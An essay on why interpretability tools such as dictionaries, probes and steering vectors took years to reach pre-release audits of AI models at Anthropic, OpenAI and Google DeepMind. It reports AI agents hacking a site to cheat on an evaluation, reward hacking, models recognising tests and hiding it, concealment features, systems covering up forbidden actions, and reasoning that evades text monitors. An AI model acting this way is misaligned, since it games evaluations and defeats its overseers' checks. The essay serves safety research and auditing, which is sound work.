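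In November 2025 OpenAI returned to circuits research. Its researchers trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted equally well. One circuit determined which mark should close a quotation in Python code. One neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double, and an attention head carried this information to the end of the text. A person can follow the whole circuit, much as with the 2020 curve detectors. But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, so they are unlikely to be sold any time soon.

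None of this was a tool for daily use. The misuse filter OpenAI described in 2025 had two stages, like Anthropic's. Cunningham and colleagues say its first stage was a fast model that checked whether the content concerned biology, and they do not describe that model as a probe.

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to learn how to cheat on an evaluation. While staff investigated, Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, a startup that studies model internals and whose backers include Anthropic. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) passes on a report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in another way.

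The two companies settled on something smaller. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, names Goodfire as one of four outside groups that will work inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will study model internals to monitor and debug training runs. Mowshowitz welcomed the help but thought it looked a lot like contract work. That description is fair because Goodfire's main readers will be researchers at the company it is assessing, although it will also publish some findings.

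Two months earlier, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reported a clear internal signal when models exploit flaws in their scoring, and described probes that detect it in real time. Here too, the tool closest to practical use was a probe. The published plan for the work at OpenAI doesn't specify which methods Goodfire will use.

### Did hiring carry the method?

Anthropic best fits the expectation that a research method reaches practice through the people who know it. Chris Olah moved there and rebuilt the programme with new colleagues, and the company later used dictionaries and attribution graphs in its audits.

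OpenAI doesn't fit so well. Several of Olah's former colleagues stayed and had the skills and access to large models, but most of them moved on to other work. The research evidently also needed someone senior who wanted it done.

Nanda brought long experience of circuits work to Google DeepMind and built up a team there, but the tools that team helped put into Gemini were probes. Joshua Engels made a similar shift. He helped find that sparse autoencoders gave no consistent advantage in classification, and he is the second author of the Gemini paper.

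The same thing happened inside Anthropic. Hoagy Cunningham, first author of an early paper on sparse autoencoders, later joined the company and led the methodology for its misuse probes. Jan Leike, who had run OpenAI's alignment work, also moved to Anthropic and gave high-level guidance on the same project. Shan Carter, from the original Circuits team, joined Anthropic's interpretability group.

Nick Cammarata took the most roundabout route. He stayed at OpenAI when Olah left and later went to Goodfire, which says its team includes founding members of interpretability efforts at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Information reported that Altman was interested in his work, so OpenAI was in effect considering paying a very high price to buy back expertise it had once employed.

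These histories suggest that hiring researchers brings in their skills more reliably than it brings in a particular method. But three companies are too few to be sure, and differences in their leaders, their budgets and how much they publish about safety could also explain which methods each one used. Researchers also tend to join employers who already want their work, so a company may have attracted people who could carry out audits because it had already decided to invest in them.

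Methods also spread without people changing jobs. Kramár and colleagues were able to test a probe design from an earlier Anthropic study simply because Anthropic had published it. A serious test would need many more companies, including some that used model internals without ever hiring anyone from this field, and dates for each hire and each first use. Much of that information is private.

### What the simple tools owe to circuits research

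A defender of circuits research could say that its real contribution was training researchers, and that sorting uses by what they required misses this. The simple tools still need people who know what to do with a model's activations, and many of those people learned by trying to reverse engineer networks. Nanda makes part of this case himself. He thinks interpretability researchers are good at coming up with unexpected explanations for a model's behaviour and have learned from experience how easily an experiment can mislead.

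Circuits research also supplied some of the ideas behind the simpler methods. The 2020 essay treated features as directions in a layer's activations, and steering vectors rely on the same assumption. The attention probe, one of the designs behind the Gemini probes, first appeared in the study that compared sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes. Anthropic's researchers learned from the company's work with dictionary features that a probe does better if it always reads the same position in the text, and they drew on this finding when they designed their early misuse probes.

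Most of these contributions from circuits research were small or may have come from other work. Researchers were adding and subtracting word meanings as directions by 2013 and had linear probes by 2016. The attention probe came from an SAE study, but it was one of the baselines that the SAEs failed to beat. Anthropic's production system did not keep the fixed reading position, because it has to score a reply as the model writes it.

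The argument about training people is harder to dismiss, but it is weaker than it seems, because any demanding research on activations would have taught similar skills, perhaps with more time spent on probes and less on dictionaries. That alternative never happened, but if it had, the misuse probes would probably look much as they do now, because their methods come from ordinary machine learning and their training data from lists of harmful and harmless requests. It is much harder to imagine the audit of Mythos Preview without the dictionaries, or the diagnosis of Opus 4.6's false report without an attribution graph, since the researchers could not have learned what to look for from a labelled contrast.

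## Why did it take years?

The length of the delay depends on which event you count from. Anthropic published its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, and five earlier events are reasonable starting points.

| Starting point | Date | Time to the audit | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zoom In*, the first Circuits essay | March 2020 | 5 years 6 months | Why was the whole line of research slow to become useful? |
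| The framework for transformers | December 2021 | 3 years 9 months | Why was it still slow after it had turned to language models? |
| The first public Claude | March 2023 | 2 years 6 months | Why did Anthropic release models without reporting a look inside them? |
| Features in Claude 3 Sonnet | May 2024 | 1 year 4 months | Why did a method that worked on a commercial model stay in the laboratory? |
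| The first alignment assessment in a system card | May 2025 | 4 months | Why did that assessment leave most of the method out? |

The five intervals overlap because they all end with the same audit. Anthropic published its framework about 21 months after *Zoom In*. The public could use Claude 15 months later, the team found features in a commercial model 14 months after that, the first alignment assessment followed after another 12 months, and the audit came 4 months later, 66 months after *Zoom In*. No release depended on the research during the first and longest of these periods, which covers the study of an old image classifier at OpenAI, the move to Anthropic, and that company's first year, when it had no product.

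The question is therefore about the pace of a science if the count starts in 2020, but about little more than one release cycle if it starts in May 2025. The dates are also publication dates. The May 2025 card already mentioned some small interpretability pilots, so on a generous count the last interval was zero.

Five things could have caused the 66-month wait, though none explains all of it. Researchers lacked a usable unit of analysis, their tools didn't work on large models, the team was aiming at a more distant goal, the field rarely tested itself against simple methods, and the people releasing models had little use for the results.

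### Neurons that made no sense

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that superposition "blocked progress for a while", until the team turned to sparse autoencoders. Chris Olah gives a similar account in research notes that Anthropic published in July 2025. Discussing the 2021 framework, he recalls that the team had no way to extract features at the time.

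The missing unit accounts well for the slow progress of circuits research, because nobody can trace connections between parts they can't identify. The remedy came in October 2023, about three and a half years after *Zoom In*, so the missing unit could explain roughly two-thirds of the longest interval, but not the two years that followed.

It is also unclear whether the field had to wait as long as it did. Amodei mentions that the sparse autoencoder was an existing technique from signal processing, and that other researchers applied it to language models at about the same time. Someone had to think of trying it, with enough recorded activations and computing power for it to work.

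Cammarata argues that neurons were hard to interpret mostly because of weak tools and old architectures. If he is right, researchers spent years looking for a replacement for the neuron when they could have used the neuron itself. Work by Shone and Dunlap gives this view some support. They compared the neurons of fine-tuned open models with those of the original versions, and the differences helped an auditor find deliberately hidden behaviour, including backdoors.

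But both studies used automated help that nobody had in 2021. Cammarata ran his experiments with large numbers of AI agents. Shone and Dunlap chose their neurons from automatically written descriptions, and often had a Claude agent make the choice. Even if the neurons were legible all along, researchers who had to look at each one themselves, in models of an older design, might have got no further than Olah's team did.

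### From 512 neurons to a commercial model

The dictionaries that Anthropic's team published in October 2023 described 512 neurons in a model with no commercial use. The team had no dictionaries for a commercial model until May 2024, so no one could have used features to audit such a model before then. The team didn't publish a way to trace circuits in one until March 2025.

Even then, the team had found only about 30 million concepts, at most 3% of the billion or more that Amodei thought a small model might contain. He also expected to find millions of circuits, of which the team had traced only a small number, by hand.

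An audit also has to fit between the last versions of a model and its launch, and the tools must work on those versions. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the company's published safety targets, includes a warning from February 2026 that interpretability work on new frontier models might take longer than the time available before their release. The warning came five months after the Sonnet 4.5 audit, so the problem had not gone away. The Sonnet 4.5 team had worked around part of it by training its dictionary on an unfinished version of the model.

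This explanation is weaker than it looks for the years before 2024. From 2021, Anthropic's researchers could access the activations of models of any size through their tool Garcon. They lacked a dictionary of features for large models, but some of the audit's steering vectors didn't need one.

Sixteen months passed between the report of features in Claude 3 Sonnet and the audit, and in that time Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Opus 4 and several other models. The need for better engineering could explain some of the delay. For instance, it took time to learn how to compare two versions of a model. But a team that badly wanted to try its features on a release could have made a rough attempt before the autumn of 2025.

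### Full understanding first

In the 3 December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that for most of its history, Anthropic's interpretability team focused mainly on a long-term effort to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. The team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the previous year. It now concentrates on research that it expects to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and it also studies how models think at other levels of detail.

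Jack Lindsey is well placed to know, since his team did the steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. His account also fits the team's best-known papers from 2021 to 2025, which explain how models do things. Few of them are about catching a model doing something wrong.

The team had always cared about safety, though. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites the opening of the 2021 framework, where Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse engineering would help explain current safety problems, identify new ones, and perhaps anticipate problems in models that did not exist yet. Anyone who shares the last hope has a reason to prefer understanding to a quick detector, because a detector can only check for problems somebody has already thought of.

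Amodei had a similar ambition in April 2025. He wanted a "brain scan" for AI models that would be very likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including a tendency to lie or to seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems they found, and scan it again, as a doctor might with an MRI. He said he would bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years.

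He also feared that this would be too late. He thought that AI systems comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work. He therefore wanted more researchers in the field and tighter export controls on chips. He argued that the controls might give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

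In the spring of 2025, Anthropic's leadership knew that interpretability was behind schedule for the use they had in mind. Amodei wrote that there was still a gap between "abstract theory" and "practical value", and described Anthropic's auditing game as a first attempt to close it.

It is hard to blame the delay on the team's choice of aim, because the audit came out before that aim changed. The December 2026 statement places the change "over the past year", which reaches back only to about December 2025, so the team produced the audit while full understanding was still its main aim. At Google DeepMind, the audit may itself have influenced the change of aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith, Neel Nanda and six others, describes the team's turn from ambitious reverse engineering to practical problems over the preceding year. When Nanda explained the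 change in a talk, the first case study he named as an influence on his thinking was the Sonnet 4.5 audit.

Both teams probably began to change before they announced it, and a phrase like "over the past year" is weak evidence of when. Still, the audit seems to have helped persuade researchers to change their priorities, as well as resulting from that change.

### A target for interpretability

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) lists dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic hopes that publishing the goals will act as a "forcing function", since many of them require departments with different managers to work together.

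In February 2026 the Roadmap included a goal for alignment assessments, due on 1 October. Anthropic would use interpretability in them and aim for it to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It would have to assess a model before the public could use it if the model was significantly more capable than those in the last risk report. Anthropic would also test the whole process on models it had deliberately made misaligned. It had only moderate confidence in the parts of the goal that involved interpretability and high confidence in the rest.

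This target was much less demanding than a brain scan. A single interpretability result would arguably have met it, if the assessors learned something useful from it that they couldn't have learned from the model's behaviour. The company had also been publishing interpretability results in its system cards since September 2025, before it announced the target.

Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October 2026. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards included interpretability evidence. It had also tested its arguments on misaligned models, though less extensively than planned. The harder part of the goal was to get interpretability results that went beyond what behavioural tests could show, and Anthropic didn't say directly in the update whether it had done so. Some results clearly did, such as the features for concealment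 in Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it was reconsidering which goals work best for alignment, and the Roadmap of that date has no interpretability goal.

Six weeks later Lindsey announced that the interpretability team was concentrating on near-term safety. The two documents are compatible, since a company can do more of something after it stops setting deadlines for it. Together, they make it hard to argue that the work took years because there was no firm public deadline.

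### Engineers, sceptics and the case for curiosity

Some critics had said early on that the field was measuring the wrong things. Stephen Casper, who later argued that auditors need white-box access, wrote in a series of posts in early 2023 that interpretability research had produced very little that an engineer could use. He thought too much of it relied on toy problems and hand-picked examples. He wanted researchers to judge a tool by whether it helped someone find or fix a flaw in a real network, and to compare it with other tools on the same task. One test he favoured was to plant a hidden trigger in a network and see which tools could find it.

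Anthropic's auditing game, published in March 2025, was a test of this kind, and so were the comparisons in which sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary probes. These tests came two years after Casper's posts. Google DeepMind's team has since said that it learned little from half a year of work on more accurate reconstructions. Practical tests in 2023 might have saved some of that time.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, was even more sceptical. He left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda he co-wrote in 2021, because he doubted that the mechanistic approach would work. After DeepMind announced its change of direction, he said that anyone could have seen it coming, and that the field ought to think about why it had let one approach dominate for so long. He thought part of the reason was an unhealthy reverence for Olah.

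Hendrycks deserves credit for taking his position early, when it was unpopular. So far, he has been right that complete reverse engineering would stay out of reach. But his scepticism would have been a poor guide to some later results. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers used the dictionaries to find problems in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, and an attribution graph helped explain why Claude Opus 4.6 had misreported a number.

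It's also unclear that better measurement would have led to an earlier audit. In 2023, a fair comparison between dictionaries and probes would probably have favoured probes, and more people would have worked on them. That might have produced misuse filters sooner. But Anthropic's auditors began by asking what had changed inside a model, without knowing what to look for, and a comparison based on labelled examples can't test how well a method answers that question. A collection of planted flaws would have included a model's ability to recognise tests only if somebody had already suspected that this would matter. In the later comparison on 56 models with planted flaws, sparse autoencoders gave the auditing agent little help. If Anthropic had taken such a result as final in 2023, it might not have had a dictionary to use in September 2025.

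Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, objects to asking for signs of usefulness, at least in the early stages of a science. He was responding to DeepMind's new approach and to the practice of justifying research by a path to impact within about ten years. He thinks the most important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody can describe their uses in advance. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before either theory existed, and then dropping any line of thought that wouldn't be useful within a decade.

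The dictionaries fit his argument fairly well. Bricken and colleagues wanted to know whether the activations of a tiny network had any readable structure, not whether a model could tell a test from real life. Two years later, researchers used the same technique to find a feature for fake or suspicious content that turned out to matter for a release assessment.

Newton and Darwin are easy examples to pick, though, because everyone knows that their curiosity led to great discoveries. The history of circuits research also includes the models Anthropic trained to have cleaner neurons, which probably hid some features while making others easier to see. Some of Ngo's colleagues replied that most progress comes in small steps, so researchers who can see a step that reduces risk should take it. And if Amodei's dates were even roughly right, a science that needed 20 years would arrive long after the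 systems it was meant to make safe.

Ngo's argument is a reason to mind the delay less, since five and a half years from a first essay to a first practical use would be quick for most basic science. It doesn't really explain why the delay happened.

### Who was asking for it?

Until 2025, the people who decided on releases mostly asked questions that could be answered without examining a model's internals. According to the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic had to determine which level of safeguards each model needed, based on what dangerous things it could do. Testers tried several versions of each model from different points in training, including some without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. They then compiled the scores achieved by any version into a report for the chief executive, the board and others.

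Behavioural tests suit this kind of question. A version of the model that rarely refuses will usually show what it can do, and considering every version's scores makes testers less likely to underestimate the risk. Knowing which features were active would have added little.

Whether a model will behave well is a different question, which Anthropic first assessed in detail in the May card. At the time, the models rarely said anything to suggest they had noticed a test. By September, the new model often pointed out that it was being tested, and its safety scores were almost perfect. Behavioural tests couldn't explain this result, so Anthropic turned to white-box methods.

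No law required such methods either. In April 2025 Amodei argued against forcing companies to scan their models, because the practice was so undeveloped that it wasn't clear what a law should require. He preferred that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

The need has grown since Amodei wrote his essay. He wrote then that none of the unexpected behaviour in AI models had yet become a major concern, and that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world use. Twenty months later, Lindsey cited AI systems, including Claude, that had attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. Investigating such an incident usually requires finding out what the model was "thinking" or what in the situation led it to act that way.

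Lindsey also worries that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its newest models, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. As this continues, monitors that read only text will miss more, so tools that read activations are more urgently needed.

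For five and a half years, interpretability tools were published long before they were used, but once there was a need, new ones reached audits very quickly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into text. The paper came out in May, but Anthropic had already used the tool to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing that model in February. The tool revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

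The tool also did well in an automated test where the answer was known. Researchers deliberately misaligned a model, and AI agents had to work out what was wrong with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even when they had no access to the data that had misaligned the model. That makes the tool useful to an outside auditor, who may never see a company's training data.

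Of the five causes, need fits the timing best. It explains why four months were enough after the first alignment assessment, when the previous twelve had not been, and why the pace picked up afterwards. Lindsey has an interest in showing that companies need his team's work, but there is other evidence for the incidents and the change in written reasoning.

This explanation has a weakness, however, because a lack of demand doesn't mean there was nothing to find. In March 2023, Anthropic listed mechanistic interpretability among the research directions that excited it most, and in the same statement it worried about a model that only pretends to be safe. So people at the company had foreseen the need in general terms well before they felt it. Earlier models could also identify tests about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, at least when asked directly. This may have made some of them behave a little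 better in tests, but nobody checked whether it did.

### Could steering have served an audit in 2023?

Some methods in the Sonnet 4.5 audit were newer than others. Some of its steering vectors came from pairs of short sentences, and making such vectors requires only access to the model's activations and an idea of what to contrast.

Anthropic had the necessary access in 2021. By the end of 2023, it was also publicly known how to steer a chat model in this way, because Panickssery and colleagues had done it with Llama 2. The technique was therefore available to Anthropic about two years before it first steered Claude ahead of a release.

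The result might not have been worth publishing. A 2023 team would have had neither a feature dictionary nor transcripts full of remarks about being tested to suggest what to look for. It could have tried steering on sycophancy, which researchers already knew about. But sycophancy is visible in a model's answers, so ordinary tests would have found most of what steering could show. Steering was so informative in 2025 because the model's answers looked perfect and researchers had a specific reason to doubt them.

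The controls would have been worse too. In 2025 the team could compare its vectors with randomly chosen features from the dictionary. In 2023 it would have had to use random directions or unrelated sentence pairs. Those controls have some value, but a random direction may not correspond to anything the model represents, so it wouldn't be surprising if the model's behaviour didn't change.

So a modest audit was possible in 2023. That weakens the two explanations people in the field tend to give first, superposition and the cost of large dictionaries. Both delayed the search for unknown features and the tracing of circuits in commercial models, but neither stopped anyone from steering a model before its release. Better explanations for the delay in steering are that the team had chosen a longer-term goal and that no assessment had yet produced a score that needed explaining.

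It also supports Casper more than Hendrycks. If researchers had regularly asked what their methods could do for someone with a model to release, they might have started with the ones that took the least effort and found out how much steering changes a model's behaviour in tests. Anthropic would then have had figures for several generations of Claude to compare with those for Sonnet 4.5. Instead, the 2025 team compared its steered model with older models it had tested without steering, so it could not tell how much the older models' results had also depended on recognising a test.
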